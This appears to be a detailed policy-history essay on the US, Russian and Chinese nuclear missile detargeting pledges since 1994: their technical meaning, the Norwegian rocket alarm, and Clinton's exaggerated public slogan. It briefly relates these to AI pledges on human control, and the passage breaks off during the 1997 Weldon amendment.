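# Nuclear detargeting pledges since 1994 and what they suggest about symbolic pledges on AI

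## What it means to aim a nuclear missile, and to stop aiming it

Nuclear detargeting means setting missiles in peacetime to have no target, or to fly to open ocean if launched, instead of aiming them at a rival's territory. The United States and Russia promised this to each other in January 1994. China and Russia did the same that September, and the United States and China in June 1998. The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (those three plus Britain and France) made similar joint declarations in 2000 and 2022. None of the promises included a way to check compliance, and the countries' forces can re-aim the missiles within seconds or minutes.

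In 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 147 to 5, with 26 abstentions, for a resolution that asks the nuclear states to continue their practice of not targeting each other or anyone else. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) includes the text. New START, the last treaty that capped US and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. Woolf (2026) argues in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that the nuclear states could start to fill the gap by reissuing their older statements about nuclear danger. Since 2024 the United States and China have also made similar promises about AI, saying that people will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. How much any such promise is worth depends on what it changes, and for detargeting the first place to look is the missile's guidance computer.

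### How a missile gets its target

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts like a thrown stone. The Minuteman III, the only land-based intercontinental missile in the US arsenal, typically flies for about 35 minutes. Its three main stages burn for 180 seconds, and a small fourth stage then steers for a little over seven minutes, as Shirriff explains in *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (2024). During that time, onboard gyroscopes and accelerometers measure how the missile turns and speeds up. The computer uses those measurements to calculate the missile's position, compares it with the planned path and adjusts the steering.

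The guidance system receives no outside signals, so an enemy cannot jam it, but the missile's owners cannot correct it either. Crews cannot recall or retarget a missile after launch, so its target must be set beforehand. It also carries no self-destruct mechanism. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) cites these limits as a reason not to keep missiles ready to fire.

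Crews aimed the first Minuteman, which entered service in 1962, by turning the whole missile in its silo to face the target. Surveyors had first found north by sighting the North Star and carried that direction down into the silo. At launch the missile could switch between two targets, but only if both lay within about ten degrees of its heading. On later models a platform inside the missile turns instead, and aiming depends mostly on data. *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026), from Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the US land-based missiles, describes the process. A program simulates the flight from a particular silo to a particular target, accounting for local gravity and the usual winds and air density, and produces a set of constants for the missile's flight program. Once those constants exist, switching from one target to another takes only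 a command. Detargeting pledges deal with this switching, while the preparation continues as before.

### Four things "aimed" can mean

Someone who says a missile is aimed at Chicago may be referring to the war plan, the targets stored in the missile's memory, the target currently selected, or an order to fire.

The war plan sets out what a country would attack, with which weapons and in what circumstances. In the United States, it is based on a series of documents that James Miller, then a senior Pentagon official, described in answers to Congress (Aftergood, *DoD Responds to Questions on Nuclear Targeting*, 2012). The president issues guidance, the secretary of defense expands on it, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turns it into direction for the planners. In August 2026 the Pentagon was preparing new guidance with more weight on tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes,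 according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Planners can make such a revision without changing any missile's peacetime setting.

Politicians do confuse detargeting missiles with giving up plans to strike. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and a partner organisation once proposed that US planners cut their Russian targets to a short list of industrial sites. A senior member of Russia's upper house objected that this would violate international law, apparently with the 1994 pledge in mind. FAS's *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study* replied that the two countries had agreed to detargeting but never to "nontargeting". Both had kept detailed plans for striking each other throughout.

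A Minuteman missile's guidance computer stores four sets of target data, one per mission, and crews can update each set separately. New data can reach the launch control centre over a command network or by satellite, and the crew's equipment then passes it to the missile.

The selected target is whichever entry is currently active. For US strategic missiles in peacetime, this is supposed to be a stretch of ocean. Miller told Congress this in 2011, and the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) repeated it.

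In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch. In the usual account, as described by the Congressional Research Service, the president picks from a book of prepared plans, proves his identity with a personal code and sends the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command. Each Minuteman missile also stores data on attack options and launch timing, which take effect only when a particular launch command arrives. An order to attack therefore specifies which attack to carry out, regardless of the missile's previous setting.

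Detargeting changes a missile's selected target but not the war plan, the stored targets or the chain of command. Some missiles carry no target data at all in peacetime, according to the FAS summary of the 1994 arrangement, but this makes little difference because crews can reload the data in seconds to minutes. Similarly, clearing the address from a car's navigation device doesn't cancel the trip, and it doesn't matter much whether the address was saved in the device or on a slip of paper.

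### Measures that sound similar

De-alerting means taking physical steps that lengthen the time needed to launch. *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, by Brown and Lewis, puts the US launch process at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) described ways to lengthen it. Crews can pin open the switch that lets a rocket engine ignite, so that someone has to go into each silo to take the pin out. They can remove the device that opens a Russian silo's lid, so that lifting the lid takes a large crane. Or they can take the warheads off and put them in storage. Warhead removal takes weeks to reverse, the work would be visible to satellites, and inspectors could confirm the result. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel called the 1994 detargeting pledge a welcome gesture with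 little military significance.

Governments have taken such steps without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush stood down the US bombers that had been kept ready to take off within minutes for decades, along with 450 older Minuteman missiles and the missiles on ten submarines. A week later Mikhail Gorbachev responded by ordering more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines deactivated. Some states have kept their warheads off their missiles as a standing practice, and in 2016 the Union of Concerned Scientists still listed China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as storing the two separately.

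The US government has been willing to detarget but not to go much further with de-alerting. In its 2022 review, the Department of Defense counted ocean targeting among its confidence-building measures and, in the same paragraph, rejected further de-alerting of land-based missiles. It worried that disabling missiles would tempt a rival to attack them, or to raise its own readiness as a form of pressure. The worry has some merit, because two states with disabled missiles might race to restore them in a crisis. Blair and colleagues addressed this risk by proposing to keep almost 600 US warheads at sea, where no first strike could reach them, so that winning the race would gain a rival very little. Whoever is right, the objection doesn't apply to ocean targeting, because ocean targeting doesn't slow a launch.

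A no-first-use pledge covers when a leader would order a nuclear strike, not how missiles are targeted or how ready they are to launch. The United States has detargeted its missiles but has never declared no first use. A government can also withdraw such a pledge by changing its written doctrine. Russia did this in November 1993, when its new military doctrine dropped the pledge the Soviet Union had made in 1982, as Blair recounted to Congress in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997).

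### Four routes to a launch

Whether the selected target could protect anyone depends on how the launch comes about.

In a deliberate attack, a leader with the authority to order a strike intentionally orders one. The missile's peacetime target setting is then irrelevant, because the attacker selects wartime targets while launching.

A launch on a false warning is also an authorised launch. The leader believes that enemy missiles are on the way and fires before they land, a practice known as launch on warning. Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines in perhaps half that time. By some estimates, this leaves a president less than ten minutes to decide.

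On January 25, 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket climb from the coast of Norway, and for the first time officials activated the briefcase from which President Boris Yeltsin could order a nuclear launch. The rocket was a US probe on its way to study the northern lights. Norway had given notice weeks before, but the message had not reached the right people. It took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea. The US-Russian pledge had been in force for almost eight months, but the missiles' target settings could not have helped, because if Yeltsin had decided to fire, a retargeting command would have gone out with the order. The pledge might have made Russian leaders more willing to doubt the alarm, but only through trust between the governments, which would have required Russian leaders to believe a promise they could not check.

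Detargeting makes the most sense for accidental launches, in which a technical fault or a mistake fires a missile without an order. No such launch has ever happened, but there have been faults. In 1964 an airman at a Minuteman silo pulled a fuse with a screwdriver, causing a short circuit that fired a small rocket, and the warhead dropped 75 feet to the silo floor. Blair and colleagues wrote that three decades later, Russian control equipment sometimes switched into combat mode for no apparent reason. If a fault like that launched a missile, a target in mid-ocean would be better than one in a city. An article in The Moscow Times, *Strategic Detargeting a Very Small Comfort*, defended the 1994 pledge on roughly these grounds, even though outsiders could not confirm the new settings.

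Two things reduce the benefit. First, the missile has to keep its peacetime setting when it launches without a command, and Blair told Congress that Russian missiles would not. Second, even a missile headed for the sea would alarm the other side. The Norwegian rocket was headed for the sea, and Russian officers needed most of their decision time to find that out.

An unauthorized launch is a deliberate launch by people without the authority to order one, whether insiders or outsiders working through a cyberattack. Miller told Congress that a missile launched this way would land in the ocean, as it would after an accidental launch. Blair thought that anyone who managed an illicit US launch could easily retarget the missile first. Both can be right, depending on who launches the missile. A rogue crew with working knowledge of its equipment could presumably change the target, while a hacker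 who could only trigger ignition might not be able to.

So the selected target could in principle matter for accidental launches and some unauthorized ones. It does nothing to prevent a launch prompted by a false warning, a risk that greatly worried Blair and many retired commanders. By contrast, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safing US Nuclear Missiles* (2015) held that disabling missiles with a safety switch would essentially eliminate accidental, erroneous and unauthorized launches.

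### What to ask of a pledge

A pledge that changes little in the hardware can still matter because of how other people interpret it. Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" when a deceitful state can make it as easily as an honest one. A "costly signal" is an act that an insincere state would find too expensive or too risky to imitate. Storing warheads so far from their missiles that reuniting them would take weeks comes closer to a costly signal than changing a target setting does. A pledge can also affect politics at home, where it serves as cover if leaders use it to claim that they have dealt with a danger and the pressure to reduce that danger fades.

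Five questions help to sort one pledge from another, on missiles or on AI.

1. What physically changes? With detargeting it is an entry in a computer. With warhead removal it is the whereabouts of a bomb.
2. Who can check it? Satellites can count submarines in port, and inspectors can look for warheads on a missile. Reading the active target in a rival's guidance computer would take a kind of access that no nuclear state has offered.
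3. How long does it take to undo? The figure means most when set beside the time a leader has to decide. A step that takes a day to reverse rules out a launch within ten minutes, and a step that takes ten seconds to reverse does not.
4. What does it cost the state that makes it? The cost may be money, readiness or a military option given up. If the answer is nothing, the rival learns little from hearing the promise.
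5. What does it let leaders claim at home? A president who says that no missiles point at the country's children may be describing a computer setting accurately, while listeners take him to mean that the missiles can no longer reach them in half an hour.

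## The US-Russian pledge of January 1994

The idea of detargeting missiles seems to have come from Moscow. Vladimir Kozin, then a senior counselor in the Russian Foreign Ministry's arms control department, wrote in *Nukes Without Targets* in The Moscow Times that the idea first came up in a small office of the ministry soon after the failed coup of August 1991. In January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin wrote to the UN secretary-general that it was obsolete for Russia and NATO's nuclear powers to keep targeting each other. A Russian diplomat then argued in a newspaper article that switching off computer programs at the launch sites would be simpler and cheaper than scrapping missiles.

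Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin began discussing targeting at their Vancouver summit in April 1993. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting News*, the Clinton administration then started reviewing ways to make the nuclear balance more stable, including detargeting. A Strategic Stability Working Group, led by the Pentagon and the Russian Ministry of Defense, did the detailed work. The group also discussed giving notice of exercises and lowering day-to-day readiness. Detargeting was one of the first measures ready, and the Moscow summit of January 1994 was a good occasion to announce it.

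### One paragraph in a long declaration

Clinton and Yeltsin signed the Moscow Declaration on January 14. The text, in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Moscow Declaration* (1994), covers subjects including trade, the space station and a new US consulate in Yekaterinburg. Only one paragraph, two sentences long, deals with detargeting. The presidents announced that they would direct the detargeting of the strategic missiles under their command, so that by May 30, 1994 "those missiles will not be targeted." They then said that for the first time in nearly half a century their countries would not operate nuclear forces, "day-to-day, in a manner that presumes they are adversaries."

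This covers strategic missiles but not bombers or shorter-range weapons. By Blair's later count, Russia had about 22,000 of the shorter-range weapons. The words "day-to-day" leave both governments free to operate their forces differently in a crisis. The presidents did not define "targeted", arrange for inspections, or require either side to tell the other if it changed its mind.

Reporters pressed an unnamed US official on these gaps the same afternoon. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1994), the official called the pledge a "strategic confidence-building measure". The official said that the two countries no longer needed to keep their forces on a hair trigger, and that the change should reassure them and everyone else and strengthen control over accidental and unauthorized launches. The pledge would not be verified. When a reporter asked whether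 the Russians had objected to verification, the official answered, "No, the issue didn't really come up."

The official grouped the pledge with other recent steps that the two countries had taken in parallel without verification, such as taking bombs off bombers. That comparison makes the pledge look more substantial than it was, because removing bombs is harder to reverse. A crew has to fetch a bomb from storage before the plane can use it again.

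Another reporter asked whether Vladimir Zhirinovsky had hurried the deal along. His extremist party had won the most votes in Russia's parliamentary election a month earlier. The official said this had played no part, and the dates support that, since the targeting talks were already eight months old when Russians voted. Still, records published by the National Security Archive (2024) show that the American team was deeply worried that Yeltsin would back away from economic reform. Both presidents must have welcomed a friendly announcement that required almost nothing of the Russian military.

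The summit's main nuclear business was an agreement on removing the Soviet nuclear weapons left in Ukraine. Clinton, Yeltsin and President Leonid Kravchuk of Ukraine signed it that same morning, and Clinton's national security adviser had said beforehand that it was expected to be the summit's "crowning achievement". Ukraine agreed to take all 460 warheads off its 46 SS-24 missiles within ten months. Two hundred warheads would go to Russia in the same period, and the United States would advance $60 million to get the exchange started. Unlike this deal, the detargeting paragraph set only a date, with no quantities, payment or removal of weapons that people could count.

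### What each side did to its missiles

The US side finished on time. On May 31, 1994 the Pentagon spokeswoman Kathleen deLaski told reporters that the United States had detargeted all the strategic missiles that it had pointed at the former Soviet Union, for the first time in 35 years. According to the Defense Department (1994), crews had aimed the 500 older Minuteman IIIs at oceans, while the newer Trident and Peacekeeper missiles contained no targeting information. (Trident is the submarine-launched missile, and Peacekeeper, also called MX, was a land-based missile with ten warheads.)

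The difference arises because a Minuteman III's computer needs a constant reference to stay aligned, so it has to hold some target. Kozin wrote that the ocean targets would be far from populated areas, shipping lanes and fishing zones.

DeLaski called detargeting "an important symbolic point". She also said that nobody could actively verify it and that crews could retarget the missiles "fairly quickly" if they had to. Critics later made much the same points more harshly. Britain had also detargeted its strategic missiles, by its own decision.

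Russia's actions are harder to establish. Kozin, writing before the deadline, expected it to withdraw the flight programs from all its strategic missiles. Pavel Felgenhauer, the defense editor of the newspaper *Segodnya*, doubted that there had been anything to withdraw. In The Moscow Times' *Strategic Detargeting*, published just after the deadline, he argued that Russian missiles normally received their targets along with the launch signal. He reasoned that American planners had prepared for war with one country and could fix their targets in advance, whereas Soviet planners had to be ready for the United States, Britain, France and China in any combination, and so needed a more flexible system. He hedged this argument with "it would seem".

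The most detailed account is Bruce Blair's testimony to a House subcommittee in March 1997. Blair was a former Minuteman launch officer who had become an analyst at the Brookings Institution, and the National Security Archive (2019) describes him as the most persistent and well-informed critic of his period. He began by saying that no one knew for sure what Russia had done, because the two governments had made no provision for checking. Blair then set out what his own research had turned up:

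- The Russian military had put its intercontinental missiles on what it called a "zero flight plan", a setting with no active target.
- The wartime targets were still in each missile's memory, which held several.
- The General Staff could use a computer network called Signal-A to override the setting. One order from a wartime command post in Moscow, Chekhov, Penza or elsewhere would re-aim every silo-based missile at the United States in ten seconds.
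- A missile launched by accident, or by someone without authority, would switch at the moment of launch from the zero flight plan back to its primary wartime target. Blair's examples of such targets included Chicago, a Minuteman silo in Montana, London, Paris and Beijing.

Blair concluded that both countries' steps had been "entirely cosmetic and symbolic". This slightly overstates his own evidence, because he also mentioned to the subcommittee that a US missile launched by mistake would land in the ocean.

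Blair also said that neither country had removed the wartime aim points from its missiles' stored targets. This conflicts with the Pentagon's statement that Trident and Peacekeeper missiles held no target data. Perhaps he was referring to Minuteman missiles, or was counting targets stored in equipment outside the missile.

### Ten seconds, a few minutes or an hour

Estimates of how long re-aiming takes vary widely. *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative* (Waller, 1997), presented to Congress the same month that Blair testified, quotes estimates from two Russian officers. General Igor Sergeyev, who commanded Russia's land-based missiles, gave his on the CBS program *60 Minutes* in January 1995, and Rear Admiral Viktor Patrushev of the naval staff gave his to a Russian magazine in May 1996. *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (Karas, 2001),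 a Sandia National Laboratories study largely finished in 1998, gives a more cautious American estimate.

| Who, and when | Which missiles | Time to re-aim |
|---|---|---|
| White House official, January 1994 | US, varying by type | minutes, not seconds |
| Kozin, early 1994 | both countries' | minutes |
| Sergeyev, January 1995 | Russian, from his war room | most in "a matter of minutes", launch included |
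| Patrushev, May 1996 | Russian, on submarines away from base | an hour |
| Blair, March 1997 | Russian in silos, and US | ten seconds |
| Karas, 1998 | both countries' | minutes |

Some of these times are consistent once it is clear which missiles and steps each one covers. Sergeyev was talking about retargeting and launching, and Blair only about retargeting. In June 1997, shortly before becoming defense minister, Sergeyev told a Moscow newspaper, in a remark Karas quotes, that his missile units could launch within a few tens of seconds. Ten seconds of re-aiming plus a few tens of seconds of launching comes to about a minute, and passing the order down could easily account for the rest of Sergeyev's "minutes". He also said that he could do all this from his war room, which supports the less familiar part of Blair's account, that Moscow could re-aim and fire the missiles centrally without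 the local crews.

Patrushev's figure of an hour applies to submarines and Blair's figure of ten seconds to silos, so the two do not contradict each other. But Blair also said that Russia kept some submarines at the pier ready to fire on warning, within 15 minutes of the first detection, so those boats can't have needed an hour. Either they had a quicker procedure than submarines at sea, or the admiral was describing how long it took to load entirely new targets.

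The disagreement about American missiles is harder to settle. The White House official said explicitly that they could not be re-aimed in seconds, while Blair thought the United States could re-aim as fast as Russia. Felgenhauer believed the Minuteman IIIs would take a while to re-aim, because each warhead had its own fixed target. His argument would fail for today's Minuteman, which can switch between stored targets, but it may have been sounder in 1994.

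By Blair's estimate, re-aiming takes little time compared with the rest of a launch. He put Russia's sequence, from the first sign of an attack to the release of its missiles, at 15 minutes, including three or four for detection and another three or four for the decision at the top. Re-aiming at Blair's speed takes ten seconds, or about 1 percent of that time. If it had taken three minutes, it would have used up 20 percent, about as much time as Yeltsin would have had to decide, and Russian planners would presumably have complained, but they did not. Felgenhauer quoted an official assurance from the military that Russia's national security had "not suffered in the least".

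### Where a stray missile would land

The pledge could not affect a deliberate attack by either side or a launch on a false warning. The pressure to launch on warning was more dangerous in Russia. According to Blair and colleagues, the Russian General Staff feared that only tens of its missiles could respond if it waited out a systematic US attack. Russia typically had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol, and most of its truck-mounted missiles were in garages. The United States had far more warheads safely at sea, so it was under less pressure to launch on warning, whatever its plans. Its defense secretary said in 1998 that it would not rely on doing so, although Blair and colleagues argued that its forces were set up to launch on warning anyway.

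The two arsenals differ in how detargeting affects an accidental launch. A Minuteman III launched by a fault before May 1994 would have flown to a target in the former Soviet Union, but after that it would have flown to empty ocean. Nobody at the White House briefing said where a Peacekeeper with no target data would land, but Blair's statement about the ocean covered US missiles in general.

There are three conflicting accounts of what happened to Russian missiles, and the pledge made them safer on only one. If Russia removed the flight programs, as Kozin expected, the pledge protected Americans from a stray Russian missile. If Blair was right, a stray missile would have gone back to its wartime target by itself. If Felgenhauer was right, a missile that launched without a signal would have had no target, but that was already true in 1993, before the pledge.

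Blair's version seems the most likely. He named the network, the command posts and the setting, whereas Kozin described an intention and Felgenhauer made an inference. The automatic switch also makes some military sense, because a force that expects to fire while under attack would want a missile to hit something even if it did not receive its retargeting command. But Blair did not say who had told him, and no outsider could examine the equipment he described, so it is reasonable to believe him, though without great confidence.

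The real safety gain was therefore on one side only, and it went mainly to people living in Russia. Americans benefited indirectly, since an accidental strike on a Russian city might well have led to a deliberate one in return.

The White House official thought it "extremely, extremely unlikely" that a missile would ever hit the ocean targets, because US controls against such launches were so good. If he was right, the pledge greatly reduced the harm an accidental US launch would do, but such a launch was already very unlikely. Blair and colleagues reported that in the fall of 1996, thieves digging for copper severely disrupted operations at some Russian nuclear weapons centers on seven occasions, and that utilities had repeatedly cut off power to weapons installations over unpaid bills. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the main system could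 still block a launch when a silo wrongly signaled that it was in combat mode, and Russian officials denied any weakening of control. Even with those reassurances, an accident was more plausible in Russia than in the United States. If Blair was right, the pledge would not have changed where a Russian missile went.

The pledge protects less against unauthorized launches, because anyone who can carry one out may well be able to re-aim the missile first. In Russia, the people most likely to usurp launch authority were senior officials rather than rogue lieutenants. During the August 1991 coup, the defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, held the power to launch for three days. Plotters in that position would also control the retargeting network. Some Russian submarine crews may also have been able to fire without codes from Moscow, according to a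 CIA report that Blair and colleagues cited. If Patrushev was right that submarines could re-aim their missiles while away from base, such a crew could probably have picked a target too.

The official's claim that detargeting would strengthen control over accidental and unauthorized launches was wrong, or at least badly worded. Detargeting did not make any launch harder, though it did change where some American missiles would land if launched.

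### The Norwegian rocket

The pledge came closest to being tested on January 25, 1995, when a research rocket alarmed Russian radar crews. This was three days after Sergeyev's television appearance and one day after Clinton told Congress that no Russian missile was pointed at America's children.

Sources disagree about how close the world came to disaster that day. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA officer, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Blair and colleagues wrote that Russian officers recognized the rocket as harmless only a few minutes before the deadline for a response. Waller told Congress that Yeltsin had taken steps toward authorizing the retargeting of Russian warheads, but gave no source. This is the only claim that would connect the alarm directly to the pledge.

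Others think the story has been exaggerated. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collected seventeen Western and Russian accounts. Pavel Podvig, a leading expert on Russia's nuclear forces, thought it highly unlikely that the alarm had reached Yeltsin that day, and quite plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. The war in Chechnya was going badly and making Russia's army look weak, so the Kremlin had some reason to remind the world of its missiles. The officers who ran the warning radars also had a reason to look indispensable, because another branch of the armed forces was trying to take over the radars. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, held that the alert did reach the briefcase automatically but was reportedly never passed to the launch crews.

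The Nuclear Museum quotes Yeltsin as claiming the next day that he had used the "little black case" and followed the rocket's path from beginning to end. The same page quotes James Woolsey, a former CIA director, who told Congress in 1996 that the incident had caused "not a full strategic alert" but a greater degree of "strategic inquisitiveness". According to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, the Russian government has never officially disclosed the details, and its military insisted that the system had stopped the alarm as it should.

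Podvig also said that Russia would not launch anything in response to a single missile and that its standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on its own territory. This is hard to reconcile with Blair's claim that launch on warning was the main option of Russia's strategic forces. Sergeyev's 1997 interview supports Blair, because the general spoke of missions to strike back while the attacker's missiles were still in flight, but it doesn't show that anyone in Moscow would have done so in response to one rocket.

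The disagreement over whether the alarm reached Yeltsin or stopped at a command center doesn't affect how to judge the pledge, because the target settings had no part in ending the alarm in either case.

The pledge may still have made Russian officers readier to doubt the alarm. Blair and colleagues thought that the milder politics of the 1990s should incline leaders to question a warning. One Russian journalist in the Russia Matters collection credited the fading of Cold War psychology and said that everyone had had "enough sense and time" to sort things out. But none of the seventeen accounts, as quoted there, mentions detargeting, and the general thaw had many bigger causes than one paragraph in a declaration. Some of the evidence also points the other way. Two Russian military newspapers later explained that the rocket had looked like a Trident missile sent to explode high in the atmosphere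 and blind the radars, which is how a massive US attack might begin. Eight months after the two countries were supposed to have stopped treating each other as adversaries day to day, Russia was still watching for an American first strike, which was only prudent given what the Tridents could do.

### The defenders' case, and the plans that stayed

No serious defender of the pledge claimed that it slowed down a launch. Kozin conceded in The Moscow Times that officers would still be on duty around the clock and could reload their computers in minutes. He still expected "far-reaching implications for strategic concepts and planning". He thought that constant psychological pressure would ease, other nuclear powers would join, and governments that had stopped aiming at each other would start to ask what their deterrence policies were for.

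His forecast about other powers was fairly good. Britain detargeted that spring, China exchanged a similar promise with Russia in September, and Yeltsin extended the idea to all of NATO in Paris in 1997.

Kozin also thought verification possible, though difficult. Technicians could attach tamper-proof electronic tags to each missile's computer, and the other side could read them by satellite. He admitted that this would hardly work for submerged submarines. A more basic problem is that if re-aiming takes ten seconds, even a perfect tag would show only that the missile had no target ten seconds ago. The tags might also do harm in a crisis, if one government was drawing up its options and the other saw hundreds of tags change at once.

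The White House official had a different argument, which may be the best one. Before the announcement, the two militaries had described to each other in detail how they would detarget their missiles. The official said that a few years earlier it would have been astonishing for the heads of Russia's missile forces to sit down with Pentagon officials at all. On this view, the pledge was a small first result of regular talks, and the talks mattered more. That is plausible, but the talks could have produced other things. The subjects the official listed as under discussion included lower readiness, which would have done more for safety.

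Karas gives the pledge some indirect support. He placed detargeting at the minimal end of a scale that runs up to destroying a missile with its launcher and warhead. He judged the stronger de-alerting proposals by whether the other side could verify them, what they cost, whether they left forces open to attack, whether both sides could undo them equally fast, and whether they interfered with arms treaties. He found none that convincingly passed. Detargeting fails on verification but does well on the rest, because it costs almost nothing, exposes no missile to attack and gives neither side much of a head start. However, it does well because it changes so little. Karas also thought that accidental nuclear war would most likely begin with a mistaken warning during an international crisis, and detargeting would not help then.

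Kozin's main hope, which concerned planning, was largely unfulfilled. Three years after the pledge took effect, the two countries could still fire more than 5,000 nuclear weapons at each other within half an hour, according to Blair and colleagues. Planners on both sides still had to guarantee the rapid destruction of thousands of targets on the other's territory, including missile silos. The pledge did not change this requirement, which came from the fear of a surprise attack.

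The pledge did change how some politicians talked. The member of Russia's upper house who objected to FAS's shorter target list said that his country "strictly adheres to" the detargeting agreement. Konstantin Kosachev, who chaired the lower house's foreign affairs committee, recalled raising the proposal with a US senator and the US ambassador, who reacted with something like "strange, we should detarget not retarget". Perhaps these remarks reflect a weak form of the norm Kozin had hoped for. FAS was surprised that Kosachev seemed unaware that the US war plan already included options for striking Russia. At the time, the two countries had close to 2,000 warheads on alert, ready to launch within minutes.

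## How the 1994 pledge was presented to the American public

Clinton regularly mentioned detargeting in his speeches, while Russian politicians brought it up only now and then. Between May 1994 and February 1997 he mentioned it at least 130 times, at fundraisers, graduations, a televised debate and three State of the Union addresses. Representative Curt Weldon, a Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research and development, put dated quotations from all 130 occasions into the record of a debate in June 1997. The quotations, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997), show how the wording changed.

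### From a promise to a slogan

The earliest quotation is accurate and close to the declaration itself. In Atlanta on May 3, 1994, Clinton said he had signed an agreement in Russia that the two countries "would no longer even point our missiles at each other." On CNN the next day, he spoke as if both sides had already detargeted their missiles, although the deadline was almost four weeks away.

That October, as the midterm elections approached, Clinton began saying that no Russian missiles were pointed at America's children. He used the line 22 times in the month before the vote, changing it to the children of Ohio, Iowa or Minnesota to suit his audience. He mostly stopped mentioning the American side of the agreement. On January 24, 1995, he said that this was the first State of the Union address since the Cold War began when "not a single Russian missile is pointed at the children of America."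 He repeated the claim on NBC two days later, the day after the Norwegian rocket alarmed Russian radar crews. Waller criticized him for not mentioning the alarm, though it is not clear how much Clinton knew about it by then.

Clinton next dropped the word "Russian". He first left it out in Des Moines on November 3, 1994, when he said that there were no missiles pointed at the children of Iowa and the United States. He put it back at another event in the city that day, so this may have been a slip. It was clearly not a slip in October 1995, when he said, again in Des Moines, that there was "not a single, solitary nuclear missile pointed at an American child tonight", and then repeated "Not one" twice. In February 1996, when he was campaigning in Iowa and New Hampshire, nine of his ten statements covered every country's missiles. On October 6, 1996, he told the audience of his debate with Senator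 Bob Dole that there were "no nuclear missiles pointed at the children of the United States tonight."

China had missiles that could reach the United States, and it had turned down American offers of a detargeting agreement. In January 1996 the New York Times reported that Chas Freeman, a former senior US official, had come back from Beijing with a message for Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser. A high-ranking Chinese official had warned against defending Taiwan, in words Freeman took as a threat to destroy Los Angeles. Nine days after the report appeared, Clinton told voters in Salem, New Hampshire, that "the Russians and others have detargeted their nuclear missiles" and that none now pointed at any American home. He did not say who the others were. Britain had detargeted its missiles, and China had made a promise to Russia, but neither step changed the targeting of any missile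 aimed at an American city.

Other statements exaggerated the pledge in different ways. In September 1994 Vice President Al Gore described it on television as "the taking of Russian missiles off alert". That would have been de-alerting, a much bigger step. In March 1995 Clinton mentioned the pledge and almost immediately praised the inspections starting that day under the START I arms treaty, which he said meant that "each of us knows exactly what the other is doing." The inspectors could check whether Russia was dismantling its weapons, but not where the remaining ones were aimed.

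Lake made the strongest claim. In a December 1994 speech he warned that "our rhetoric must not outpace reality", but he also used the line about Russian missiles. By October 1996 he was saying that Russian detargeting had "eliminated the risk to us of an accidental launch." At a Senate hearing the following March he said only that it had "very significantly reduced" the possibility. Even the weaker claim was too strong, since detargeting does not make a launch any less likely.

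### How far to trust the counts

Weldon attributed 130 statements to Clinton and 22 more to Gore and other officials. In March 1997, J. Michael Waller, vice president of the American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, had told Weldon's subcommittee that Clinton, Gore and four or five other senior officials had made the claim at least 147 times by the end of 1996. In at least 33 of those statements, Clinton or Gore said that no nuclear missiles at all were aimed at the United States.

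The two counts are not independent, because Waller's organisation also compiled Weldon's list. Both men opposed the administration's policy and wanted a national missile defense, so they had a reason to count generously. Waller also criticised other policies, including supercomputer sales to Russian weapons laboratories and international loans to Moscow.

The list is still mostly accurate. About 33 of the 130 quotations from Clinton cover every country's missiles, which fits Waller's figure. Some of these are short excerpts, and a listener may have known from the previous sentence that Clinton meant Russia. Weldon's figure of 22 for the other officials is a little high, since the record prints only 18 quotations from them. He also spoke as if Clinton had used the line about America's children 130 times, but fewer than half of the quotations mention children.

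The list's heading also overstates what Clinton said. According to the heading, he assured Americans that Russian missiles "no longer threaten the United States", but he nearly always made the narrower claim that they were not pointed at the country. He came close to the broader claim in June 1995, when he told a convention of physicians that the end of the Cold War meant "we don't have to worry about nuclear annihilation."

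Clinton's omission matters more than the exact total. Waller (1998) reports in *No nukes pointed this way?* that he never said in his speeches that Russia could re-aim its missiles within minutes. His officials had been open about this with reporters in 1994 and then with Congress. On July 1, 1996, Defense Secretary William Perry wrote to a House committee that "there are no procedures to verify detargeting" and that American crews could quickly get their missiles ready to launch. Weldon (1997) quoted the letter in *Opening Statement of the Honorable Curt Weldon* and complained that it did not say how fast Russia could reverse its own step. Clinton used the line 27 more times after Perry sent the letter. Voters at his rallies heard only the slogan, while reporters and members of Congress could learn the pledge's limits by asking.

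The slogan almost disappeared after Clinton won re-election. The list has 50 entries for 1996 and one for early 1997, and by July 1998 Waller's total had risen only from 130 to 131. Perhaps Clinton no longer needed the slogan, or perhaps criticism in Congress discouraged his speechwriters from using it. Either way, the timing suggests it was mainly a campaign slogan.

### The Weldon amendment

On June 20, 1997, Weldon proposed an amendment to the annual defense bill. It gave the president until January 1, 1998 to certify three things to Congress:

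- whether the United States could verify by technical means that a Russian intercontinental missile was, or was not, targeted at a site in the United States
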